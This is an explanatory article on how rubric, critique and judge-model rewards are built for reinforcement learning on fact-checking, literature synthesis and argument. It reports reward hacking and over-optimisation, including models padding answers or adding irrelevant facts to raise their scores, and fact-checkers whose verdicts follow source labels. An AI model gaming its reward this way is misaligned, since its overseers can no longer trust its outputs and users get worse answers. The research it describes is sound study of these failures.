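# Rubric- and critique-based rewards for reasoning tasks without exact answers

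## Fact-checking, synthesis and argument as training tasks

Rubric-based and critique-based rewards are ways to score a language model's work during training when no answer key exists. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria, usually specific to one question, and a second language model decides which of them the work meets. With critique-based rewards, a second model looks for flaws in the work, and the score depends on what it finds. Researchers have tried both on reasoning tasks that end in prose: checking a factual claim, synthesizing the literature on a question, and making or assessing an argument.

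Both methods belong to reinforcement learning, a form of machine learning in which a system repeatedly attempts a task, gets a score (the reward) for each attempt, and shifts towards the kind of attempt that scored well. From 2024 on, reinforcement learning brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where a short program can compute the reward. Whether it can bring similar gains in fact-checking or philosophy depends largely on what provides the reward instead.

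### The training loop

A language model generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece at random according to probabilities that its internal parameters fix. Two runs on the same question therefore usually give two different texts, and training exploits the difference. One step goes as follows:

1. The training program takes a prompt, such as a mathematics question, from a stock of prompts.
2. The model in training, which the field calls the policy, produces several complete attempts. Each attempt is a rollout, and it includes any reasoning and any searches along the way.
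3. A grader gives each rollout a score.
4. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that text like the high-scoring rollouts becomes more probable and text like the low-scoring ones less.

The program then moves on to other prompts, and in a long run it returns to the same ones many times. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) finds it remarkable that such a simple cycle also improves answers to questions outside the training set, and even in some domains the set doesn't cover. The policy has no model solution to copy and learns only from its own attempts, so some attempts must be better than others for it to improve.

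In mathematics and code, an ordinary program can grade an output by checking it against a known answer or a test. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on such grades. In Lambert's example, the task is to sum all primes below 20. The program extracts the final number from the response, compares it with 77, and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the program runs the policy's function on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Many different functions can pass, so a verifiable task needs a test but not necessarily a single right answer.

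Rewards based on automatic marking take little computation, give the same result every time and are hard to earn by luck. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rewards for a correct final answer and the required format, without constraining its reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For DeepSeek-R1, the company assembled about 80,000 reasoning prompts: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. According to the paper's supplement, they left out mathematical proofs because it was difficult to determine whether a proof was correct.

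The algorithm that turned these scores into updates was Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek had introduced in an earlier paper on mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares the rollouts for one prompt with each other. If a group of G rollouts has rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

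that is, its score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the rollout more probable and a negative one makes it less so. Suppose that 4 of 16 rollouts reach the right answer. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The rare success gets the larger push. If all 16 are right, or all 16 wrong, every score equals the mean and the prompt teaches the policy nothing. As *OR Else* (2026), a paper on a variant of the algorithm, notes, how informative the estimate is depends on the size of the group and on how diverse its rewards are.

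The formula can use rewards from any grader that outputs a number. The rewards don't have to be 0 or 1, or come from a program.

### What can be checked and what cannot

A reward based only on the final answer doesn't measure the quality of the reasoning behind it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes this as a weakness even for tasks that have exact answers. In mathematics the weakness is often tolerable, because bad reasoning seldom produces the correct answer, but it is more serious in fact-checking, synthesis and argument.

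**Fact-checking** comes closest to having an answer key. The policy receives a claim, finds or receives evidence, and gives a verdict, which a program can compare with the label that a professional fact-checker or annotator assigned. The number of possible verdicts varies by dataset. According to *OpenFC* (2026), a paper on training fact-checking models, the scientific dataset SciFact has two labels in use, supported and refuted, while the health dataset HealthFC has three. AVeriTeC, a widely used collection of real-world claims, has four labels, which are supported, refuted, "not enough information" and "conflicting evidence".

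With so few labels, a policy that guesses between two equally common verdicts is right half the time, and the reward reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. On the harder labels, a policy may be right too rarely for a verdict-based reward to reinforce much. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that in the second public competition on AVeriTeC, no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims with insufficient or conflicting evidence.

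A fact-checker may also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a test that changes only the source label on the evidence. The change altered 16–50% of the confident verdicts of Veri-R1, a fact-checker trained with reinforcement learning, and 4–23% of those of several general-purpose Qwen3 models. These results show that a verdict can depend on the publisher's name, but they do not isolate the effect of training, because the models differ in other ways.

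Explanations, unlike verdicts, have no labels. Two sound explanations of one verdict may draw on different parts of the evidence, so comparing them with a single reference text would penalise a good explanation for differing from it. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), which adapts explanations to their audience, instructs its auditing model to accept both as long as each part of the evidence is sufficient. *REFLEX* (2025), a system that produces verdicts with explanations, scores the verdicts against labels but evaluates the explanations through human comparison and a model judge that rates how misleading, informative, sound and readable they are. The unlabelled part of the task is also growing. *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), an entry in a fact-checking competition, traces the field's progress from verdicts to short justifications and then to full articles that a fact-checking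 organisation could publish. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites an experiment in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw none.

**Literature synthesis** has many small parts that can be checked, but no single correct answer overall. A program can establish that a cited paper exists, that its authors and date are right, and that a quotation appears in it. Checking whether the cited passage supports the sentence takes more reading, but someone with both texts can usually settle it. Nobody has a complete list of what belongs in the synthesis. The reference list of a published review records one team's choices at one date, so a grader that used it as a key would give no credit for an important paper the team missed. There is also no key for how much weight a small, careful study deserves against a large, sloppy one.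 Rewarding only the checkable parts would favor a report with three safe references over a broad one with forty, two of them faulty.

**Argument** has the least that a grader can check. If an argument is stated formally, a program can test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A program can also catch some incoherence, such as a model giving "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. Most philosophical arguments are not stated formally, and their conclusions remain disputed. Philosophers have not agreed on whether free will is compatible with determinism, so no grader can mark an answer to that question right or wrong. They can still agree that a particular argument begs the question, or that an objection misses its target. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) relies on this in one of its three benchmarks, a dataset called LMCA,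 for which experts rated arguments against a position without having to settle the position itself. The grade therefore rests almost entirely on expert judgement, whereas a fact-check can at least be compared with a label.

### Substitutes for the answer key

A rubric breaks the vague question "is this good?" into narrower ones. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibition. Anyone can check its criterion that the response list exactly five artifacts, but whether the response conveys intrigue and mystery, another criterion, is still a matter of opinion. A language model acting as a judge grades the output on each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted share of criteria met. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* that a verifiable reward is then a rubric with a single criterion.

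A critic works from the other end. It reads the output and states what is wrong with it, for example that a cited trial measured a different outcome, and the reward falls when the objection holds up. Nobody has to write down beforehand what a good answer contains, which is a real convenience for open questions. But a critic can also report flaws that do not exist, so the method needs a validator, an outside check on whether the flaw is real. (Older writing on reinforcement learning uses "critic" for a component that predicts future reward. GRPO does without that component, and the two share only the name.)

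The remaining option is to collect expert ratings of a sample of outputs and train a judge to reproduce them. This is based on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind the first widely used chatbots. In that method, people choose between two responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.

Rubrics, critics and trained judges all produce a proxy reward, a number that stands in for quality. A rubric covers only what its writer thought of, and a critic can't penalise a flaw it doesn't detect. A judge trained on ratings learns to reward whatever tended to accompany high ratings in the sample, which may include length or a confident tone. These errors matter more in training than in scoring a few ordinary outputs, because training generates an enormous number of outputs and reinforces the ones that score highest, including any that do so by mistake. Researchers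 call it over-optimisation when the proxy reward keeps rising while the intended quality stalls or falls, and reward hacking when this happens because the policy has come to exploit a particular fault in the grader.

The classic measurement is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, and then optimised language models against the proxies. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward fitted the formula R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the language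 model's output probabilities have moved from their starting point, and α and β depend on the proxy. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A penalty on moving away from the starting model, a common safeguard, worked no better in their setting than stopping early.

Training a reward model on more comparisons helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived how much real improvement a given number of comparisons can support, and confirmed the pattern with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. The gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million therefore raises the ceiling by a factor of only about 1.4, and pushing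 K beyond log M risks over-optimisation. The formula applies to reward models fitted to pairs of responses. It does not carry over to a general-purpose model that grades against a rubric, which has no direct counterpart to M, but over-optimisation is still a concern there.

The effect also occurs outside synthetic set-ups. DeepSeek's supplement reports that during training with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept increasing while performance on competitive programming problems declined.

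### What a task must offer

Guo and colleagues attributed their success mainly to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power. For tasks without an answer key, these requirements become four conditions.

Training takes many prompts. DeepSeek used 80,000 reasoning questions, and Gunjal and colleagues' rubric experiments used about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science. Exams and programming contests had already produced many questions with answers or tests attached. Claims and research questions are easy to find, but the material needed to grade the responses often is not.

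Training requires a grader cheap enough to run on every rollout. In one of DeepSeek's smaller runs, each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, so 512 outputs had to be graded before the next step. An expert who spent ten minutes on each would need about 85 hours. Rubrics multiply the work when each criterion is graded separately. With 20,000 prompts, 16 rollouts per prompt and 7 to 20 criteria, a single pass through the data takes between 2.2 and 6.4 million decisions. People can't grade at that volume, which favours small, inexpensive judge models that are also likely to be easier to fool.

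Training needs scores that separate better attempts from worse ones. With right-or-wrong rewards, all the attempts in a group can get the same score, and Lambert reports that many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves 20–80% of the time. Rubric scores seldom tie exactly, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which inflates small differences. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores were 0.2 and 0.9 or 0.61 and 0.62. If the 0.01 gap is noise in the judge, it affects the policy as strongly as a real difference would.

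Detecting over-optimisation takes a grader that had no part in the training, such as human experts, a panel of stronger judges, or a related test that has an answer key. Grading held-out prompts with the same judge used in training catches overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones, but not over-optimisation. In over-optimisation, as Lambert explains, the model gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old, but the score doesn't quite measure what was intended.

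## From a written rubric to a reward

The four steps in turning a rubric into a reward are writing the criteria, weighting them, scoring an output against them, and combining the scores into one number. GRPO uses only that number, so a mistake at any step directly affects training.

### Writing the criteria

HealthBench, a test of medical advice that OpenAI released in 2025, is the usual model for expert-written rubrics. It contains 5,000 conversations, each ending with a message from a member of the public or a health professional, and the AI model being tested writes the next reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries, and the rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

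Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, reproduce a case in which a clinician's haemophilia patient is still bleeding after treatment and has falling blood pressure. A reply earns 10 points for telling the clinician, within the first two sentences, to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation, and 8 for giving a specific dose of the missing clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. Another 34 "consensus" criteria recur across 3,671 of the conversations and cover more general requirements, such as stating an emergency referral clearly.

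Few projects can hire 262 physicians, so for *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write the rubrics, giving it each question and a reference answer that the policy never saw. They asked the model for 7 to 20 criteria, each clear enough for a non-expert to mark without looking anything up. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The reference answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours, and the rubric lists that recommendation as an essential criterion.

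A rubric written this way can be no more reliable than the question and reference answer behind it. In a chemistry example from the same paper, the reference answer is only that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric has seven criteria, so most of them came from the rubric writer's knowledge. The question contains the non-word "immulcifiers", probably a misspelling of "emulsifiers", and one of the more heavily weighted criteria requires the answer to explain how immulcifiers affect solubility.

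Other methods don't need a reference answer. *OpenRubrics*, by Liu, Xu and colleagues, has a model compare a preferred answer with a rejected one and derive criteria from the differences. These criteria cover both explicit constraints and more general qualities. A model can also write a rubric from the question alone, though this worked less well in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

### Weights and marks

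The HealthBench physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. Gunjal and colleagues had the rubric writer label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", meaning a common mistake. For the weighted sum, they converted these labels to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, respectively.

The sign of a criterion's weight has to match its wording. A positive weight for a pitfall works only if the criterion describes avoiding the mistake, and the paper states that its pitfalls are worded this way. Its sample rubrics are less consistent. The pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric is that the answer does not mention the risks of overcorrection, so its weight of −1 correctly penalises a mistake. The pitfall in the boric acid rubric also has a weight of −1, but it says that the answer must not make a certain false assumption, so a good answer would be penalised for meeting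 it.

The judge typically marks one criterion at a time, and even experts don't always agree on whether an output meets it. OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on whether replies met HealthBench's consensus criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that the physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. They mostly agreed on clearly good or bad replies and differed on borderline ones. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI uses to grade HealthBench, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

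Most of the variation in the physicians' marks was specific to the case. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of it, so strict or lenient physicians were not the main source of the disagreement, and neither were vague criteria. Missing context in the conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Questions with more context might therefore improve the marking somewhat, but missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

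A judge can mark a criterion yes or no, or a program can read the probabilities that the judge assigned to "yes" and "no", which show how confident it was. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that with any of these marks, a criterion's actual influence on the reward differs from its assigned weight. The influence is the weight multiplied by the criterion's reward gain, which is the average mark of responses that truly meet the criterion minus the average mark of those that don't.

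For yes-or-no marks, the gain is the judge's rate of correct "yes" verdicts minus its rate of false ones, so a perfect judge would have a gain of 1 on every criterion. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of about 0.37. If a judge has a gain of 0.9 on a criterion with weight 0.3 (whether an answer gives sample sizes) and a gain of 0.4 on one with weight 0.8 (whether it avoids a false causal inference), the effective weights are 0.27 and 0.32. The two criteria then count nearly equally in training, although the rubric's author meant the second to count for more than twice as much as the first.

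Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the marks so that every criterion has the same gain made the rankings worse, even with access to the true labels. On one dataset, the share of response groups that the reward ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because stretching the marks of a poorly judged criterion also stretches their errors. Capping how far any one criterion could separate two responses worked better. Both percentages are for marks based on the judge's confidence. With yes-or-no marks, the share was only 31.4%, because they produce many ties and the measure counts a tie between unequal responses as a mistake.

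### The weighted sum

The usual reward, the weighted share of criteria met, is what Gunjal and colleagues call explicit aggregation. For a rubric of k criteria with weights w₁ to w_k, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where c_j is 1 if the output meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so that long and short rubrics are comparable.

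As an invented example, take the question of whether a supplement prevents migraines. The largest randomised trial found no effect. Several observational studies, which merely compare people who take the supplement with people who don't, found fewer attacks among the takers. The rubric has four criteria, and the policy produces four answers:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
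| States the largest trial's null result | 1.0 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Separates randomised from observational evidence | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Gives sample sizes | 0.3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Does not infer causation from observational data | 0.8 | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Reward** | | 0.893 | 0.357 | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| **GRPO advantage** | | +1.32 | −0.82 | +0.61 | −1.11 |

The weights add up to 2.8. Answer A meets criteria worth 2.5, so its reward is 2.5 / 2.8, or 0.893. The mean of the four rewards is 0.5625 and their standard deviation about 0.25, which gives the advantages in the last row.

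Answer C reports the trial, sorts the evidence correctly and gives the sample sizes. It then concludes that the supplement works, because people who take it have fewer migraines. That conclusion is wrong and would mislead someone looking for advice. C's advantage is still positive, and GRPO applies one advantage to the whole rollout, so the update makes text like C more probable, including the false inference. Answer D, which might be a vague paragraph advising the reader to see a doctor, meets the causal criterion only because it claims so little.

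Rewording the causal criterion as a penalty of 0.8 for making the inference would not help. Every answer would score exactly 0.8 points lower, and GRPO removes such a shift when it subtracts the mean. Raising the criterion's weight would help only above 1.65, which is well over the weight of the trial result itself. Above 2.35, D would get a positive advantage too. C's advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If B and D had been as good as A, C would have fallen below the mean, so the problem is worst early in training, when good answers are rare.

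HealthBench uses a variant of the formula. It adds the points of all the criteria that a reply meets, including negative ones, divides by the total of the positive points alone, and counts any result below 0 as 0. In the haemophilia case, the reply that Ravichandran and colleagues graded mentioned fluids but did not tell the clinician to call for help and gave no dose. Its total was 7 − 10 = −3 out of a possible 25, which becomes 0. Adding the dose would raise the score only to 0.2, because a reply without the emergency call both misses 10 points and loses another 10. Large weights can thus keep other criteria from outweighing a critical one in a sum. In training, though, the cut-off at 0 may give several bad replies the same reward although some are much worse than others.

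A weighted sum gives partial credit, unlike a right-or-wrong reward. The four criteria in the migraine example allow 14 different rewards. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) explains that such intermediate scores help early in training, when most outputs are imperfect and the policy needs to learn which are less bad. The sum also reduces noise if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent, because they partly cancel out. Errors that the judge repeats on every criterion, such as those caused by a preference for confident prose, don't cancel out.

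Averaging does not fix the problem with answer C, where meeting easy criteria makes up for a serious failure. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this effect by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculating the reward under a weighted sum. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. After training on such a reward, the model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria for the case.

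### One score for the whole rubric

The main alternative is implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the output and the entire rubric, with the importance labels, and returns one rating from 1 to 10. The training program then rescales the rating to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the judge can treat a single error as decisive. If the judge gave answers A to D ratings of 9, 3, 4 and 2, the mean would be 4.5 and C would get a negative advantage. Implicit aggregation also takes less compute, since each rollout needs one rating instead of a verdict on every criterion. But the judge may overlook the false inference, and the rating alone doesn't show which criteria influenced it.

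A compromise is to keep the sum but group related criteria, giving an output credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it. If the migraine rubric grouped the trial result, the separation of evidence and the causal criterion together, output A would still score 0.893, while B and C would drop to 0.107 and D to 0, so only A would have a positive advantage.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares the three methods using identically worded medical criteria. The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and each figure below averages three training runs. "Detailed rubrics" are HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations, the kind of rubric used in training. The consensus criteria were not used in training and test whether the reply gets the main decision right for the user.

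| Reward used in training | Detailed rubrics | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Training on the weighted sum raised the score that researchers usually report but halved the score on the consensus criteria. Both alternatives did better than the weighted sum on both measures, but still scored well below the untrained model on the consensus criteria. Their advantage also varied by field. In science, where criteria often require a derivation, scoring the whole rubric at once or grouping the criteria without changing them recovered at most 3.2 points of the loss. A language model, not a physician, marked the replies in all these tests, though a judge from another company gave nearly the same ranking.

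The main theoretical argument for marking criteria separately is that judge errors average out. These results suggest that this averaging matters less in practice than the way a sum lets criteria compensate for each other, but they do not show that a single score is safe. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy to write short fiction using one score from a fixed rubric. The policy's rewards rose steadily until they were close to the maximum, but its win rate against the starting model, according to a stronger judge, did not consistently improve.

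Motwani and colleagues replaced the ratings with comparisons. The judge, a frozen copy of the starting model, picks the better of two rollouts on one criterion, and a rollout's reward is the share of the other rollouts that it beats. The rewards cannot all drift towards the maximum, because one rollout's win is another's loss. Combined with a schedule that adds criteria during training, this method reached a win rate of about 75% in fiction, against 55–65% for the fixed rubric, and it also did better than question-specific rubrics on HealthBench. But comparing every pair takes a lot of compute, because a group of 16 rollouts has 120 pairs and each needs a verdict on every criterion in use.

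### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues tested explicit and implicit aggregation on a larger scale. They assembled 20,166 medical questions, half of them about diagnosis, and 20,625 science questions, mostly in chemistry and physics. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and its o3-mini wrote the science rubrics, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the judge was GPT-4o-mini. Training lasted 300 steps, with 16 rollouts per question.

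For comparison, they trained the same policy with two rewards that used no rubric. In one, the judge rated each response from 1 to 10. In the other, it compared the response with the reference answer before rating it on the same scale. They also tried a generic rubric that applied the same four equally weighted criteria to every question: whether the response was correct, complete, concise and helpful.

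Implicit aggregation did best overall. In the version of the paper for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Gunjal and colleagues report that their best rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 judge by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Both gains are relative, so a 31% improvement on a score of 25 would bring it to about 33. In the first version, from July 2025, they reported a gain of up to 28% on a HealthBench subset of 1,000 conversations.

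The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but is stronger evidence in one respect, because that test has an answer key. On HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training rollouts and the final models, so over-optimisation could account for part of the gain. The lead over the judge with a reference answer was also much narrower, described in the paper as small but consistent.

A smaller experiment helps to separate the effect of the reference answer from that of the rubric. The researchers trained on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, for which physicians' rubrics already existed, and tested on 1,000 others:

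| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| 1-to-10 judge | 23.9% |
| 1-to-10 judge with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added about 8 points over a plain judge, and so did giving it a rubric written without the reference answer. A rubric based on the reference answer added 12. Showing the judge the reference answer, with no rubric, therefore provides much of the gain. A policy trained to imitate the expert answers, with no reward, scored only 20.4%.

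The physicians' rubrics did no better than the model's, even though the test used physicians' criteria. The difference of 1.1 points is too small to favour either, but the result suggests that a good reference answer can replace much of the work of writing rubrics by hand. Using a stronger model to write the rubrics was a poor substitute for a reference answer. Without reference answers, rubrics from six models led to scores between 31.1% and 34.2%, and those from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to a score within a point of that from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

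The reference answers also made rubrics more useful for telling good responses from bad. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 clinician-approved answers and had a model make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning. Judges of every size picked the better answer more often with a rubric than without, and small judges gained most. Rubrics written without reference answers helped less. This damage is probably easier to spot than the differences between 16 rollouts from one policy, so the test may overstate how accurately judges can compare rollouts.

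In training, small judges benefited unevenly from the rubric. It raised the policy's score from 22.0% to 26.7% with a 7-billion-parameter judge, but only from 24.9% to 25.0% with a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family.

The rubric's content mattered more than its weights. The generic rubric did worse than the question-specific ones, which Gunjal and colleagues attribute to its leaving out each question's requirements and common mistakes. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 34.9%, while removing the importance labels instead raised it to 38.8%. One possible reason the weights mattered less is that answers that meet the important criteria tend to meet the others too, so weights seldom change the ranking.

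Removing the pitfall criteria left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were not specific enough, since writing a good one means predicting which mistakes a model will make, and that often takes a human expert. The inconsistent wording in the sample rubrics may also have contributed. Answer C fails a criterion of this kind, a ban on a particular false inference, and these model-written rubrics seem to have supplied such criteria least well.

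## Rewards for fact-checking

A factual statement needs less of a rubric than most prose because a grader can look for evidence that settles whether it is true. Researchers have used such evidence to set rewards by scoring the final verdict on a claim, counting the supported statements in a longer answer, or rejecting any answer that contains an error. Community Notes, the crowd-sourced fact-checking system on the social network X, instead uses ratings from people who usually disagree.

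### Rewarding the right verdict

*OpenFC* trains Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to check claims on the web. At each step the model can search, open a page, or stop and give one of four verdicts, with a limit of 30 searches and page visits. The software removes pages published after the claim and pages from professional fact-checkers, so the model can't simply look up the answer.

Training starts with imitation. A larger open model worked through claims while GPT-5.1 reviewed its steps and corrected some of them, and the researchers kept 4,361 of the resulting examples, all with the right verdict. Reinforcement learning follows, on 7,483 claims that the model still got wrong at least once in three attempts. Each rollout can earn:

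- 1 for a verdict that matches the label
- up to 0.15 for economical searching
- 0.05 for correct formatting

The search bonus depends on the shortest correct rollout in the group that used more than three searches or visits. If that rollout used five, rollouts with five or six earn the full bonus, those with seven or eight earn half, and those with nine or ten earn a quarter. Rollouts with three or fewer earn no bonus, so the model isn't rewarded for stopping before it has searched enough. As the formula is written, a wrong rollout can also earn the bonus if another in its group was right.

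The researchers tested the model on six datasets, three of which had supplied training claims. Averaging the reported accuracies within each half gives:

| Model | Datasets used in training | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 58.8% | 42.4% |
| After imitation | 66.6% | 48.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 84.1% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with its own search | 73.8% | 56.1% |

Reinforcement learning helped on both halves, but OpenFC's lead over GPT-5.4 comes almost entirely from the datasets it trained on. Part of that lead may come from learning each dataset's labelling conventions rather than from better fact-checking.

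Plain GRPO, without the search bonus or any adjustment for rare labels, raised accuracy on AVeriTeC from 66.2% to 71.6% but lowered a score that counts all four labels equally from 46.5 to 37.8. This is consistent with a model that improved on common verdicts and worsened on rare ones. The full method raised the second score to 52.2, partly by making updates 1.5 times as large for "not enough information" and 1.2 times as large for "conflicting evidence". These comparisons rest on one training run each.

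OpenFC's reward doesn't depend on what the pages contained or on whether the model's explanation follows from them. A model can reach the right verdict by guessing, by checking half of the claim, or from memory. GPT-5.4 scored 79.3% on SciFact both with and without search, so its correct verdicts there are a poor measure of how well it uses evidence.

He, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Veri-R1*, added evidence to the reward. They used two datasets, FEVEROUS and EX-FEVER, in which annotators had marked the passages that settle each claim. They kept only claims on which GPT-4o, given the evidence, got both the label and the passages exactly right, which was about 70% of them. The policy can search a fixed collection up to three times, and then gives a verdict and lists its evidence. Its reward is

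$$R = 2w \cdot [\text{verdict correct}] + \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|} + f$$

where P is the set of passages the model cites, G is the annotators' set, and f is 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise. The bracket is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. The middle term falls when the model misses a passage or cites an irrelevant one. The weight w is 1 if the model cites all of G, 0.5 if it cites more than half, and 0 otherwise. Claims labelled "not enough information" always have a weight of 1, because they often lack clear evidence.

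Suppose a claim has two parts, each with one passage in G. The model checks only one part and correctly answers "supported". It has cited exactly half of G, so w is 0 and the reward is 0 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Without the weight, the reward would be 3.5, close to the 4 for a complete check. When He and colleagues removed the weight, the share of the Qwen model's responses that cited all the evidence fell sharply after about 60 steps. It recovered somewhat but stayed below that of the model trained with the weight.

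Training improved the evidence more than the verdicts. On FEVER, a dataset held back for testing, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's verdict accuracy rose from 62.8% to 69.6%, while the share of responses with both the right verdict and exactly the right evidence rose from 19.0% to 49.1%. On SciFact that share reached 38.8%, mostly because the test relaxes the evidence requirement for "not enough information" claims. The share was 90.3% on those claims, but only 11.4% on supported claims and 14.8% on refuted ones. Exact matching can reject equally good evidence, and correct citations don't prove that the model based its verdict on them. Veri-R1's confident verdicts often changed when testers altered only the source label.

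### Counting supported claims

A biography or explanation written by a model may contain dozens of claims, and no dataset has a label for each. Training the model on mathematics and code does not reliably make such answers more accurate. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) found that, on average across six benchmarks, 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims were supported, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training.

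Their reward uses VeriScore, an automatic checker that works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into separate claims that someone could check.
2. A program runs a web search for each claim.
3. A language model decides whether the search results support the claim.

The basic reward is precision, the share of an answer's claims that are supported. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer, far too slow for training. Researchers at Meta cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel on 32 GPUs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, which had to answer from memory, without a search tool.

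A model can raise its precision by saying less, because it is easier to get one fact right than fifty. Training Llama to imitate its own most precise answers, before any reinforcement learning, cut the average number of supported claims from 23.5 to 17.5. A reward for detail discourages short answers but can be earned with irrelevant facts. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

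The combined reward therefore has terms for precision, detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot [\text{better than the reference answer}]$$

Here T is the number of claims and F the number with support. For the last term, the original Llama model compares the answer with one from a reference model, and the term adds μ if it prefers the new answer. Badly formatted answers get −1. The researchers trained the model with different weights λ and μ:

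| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
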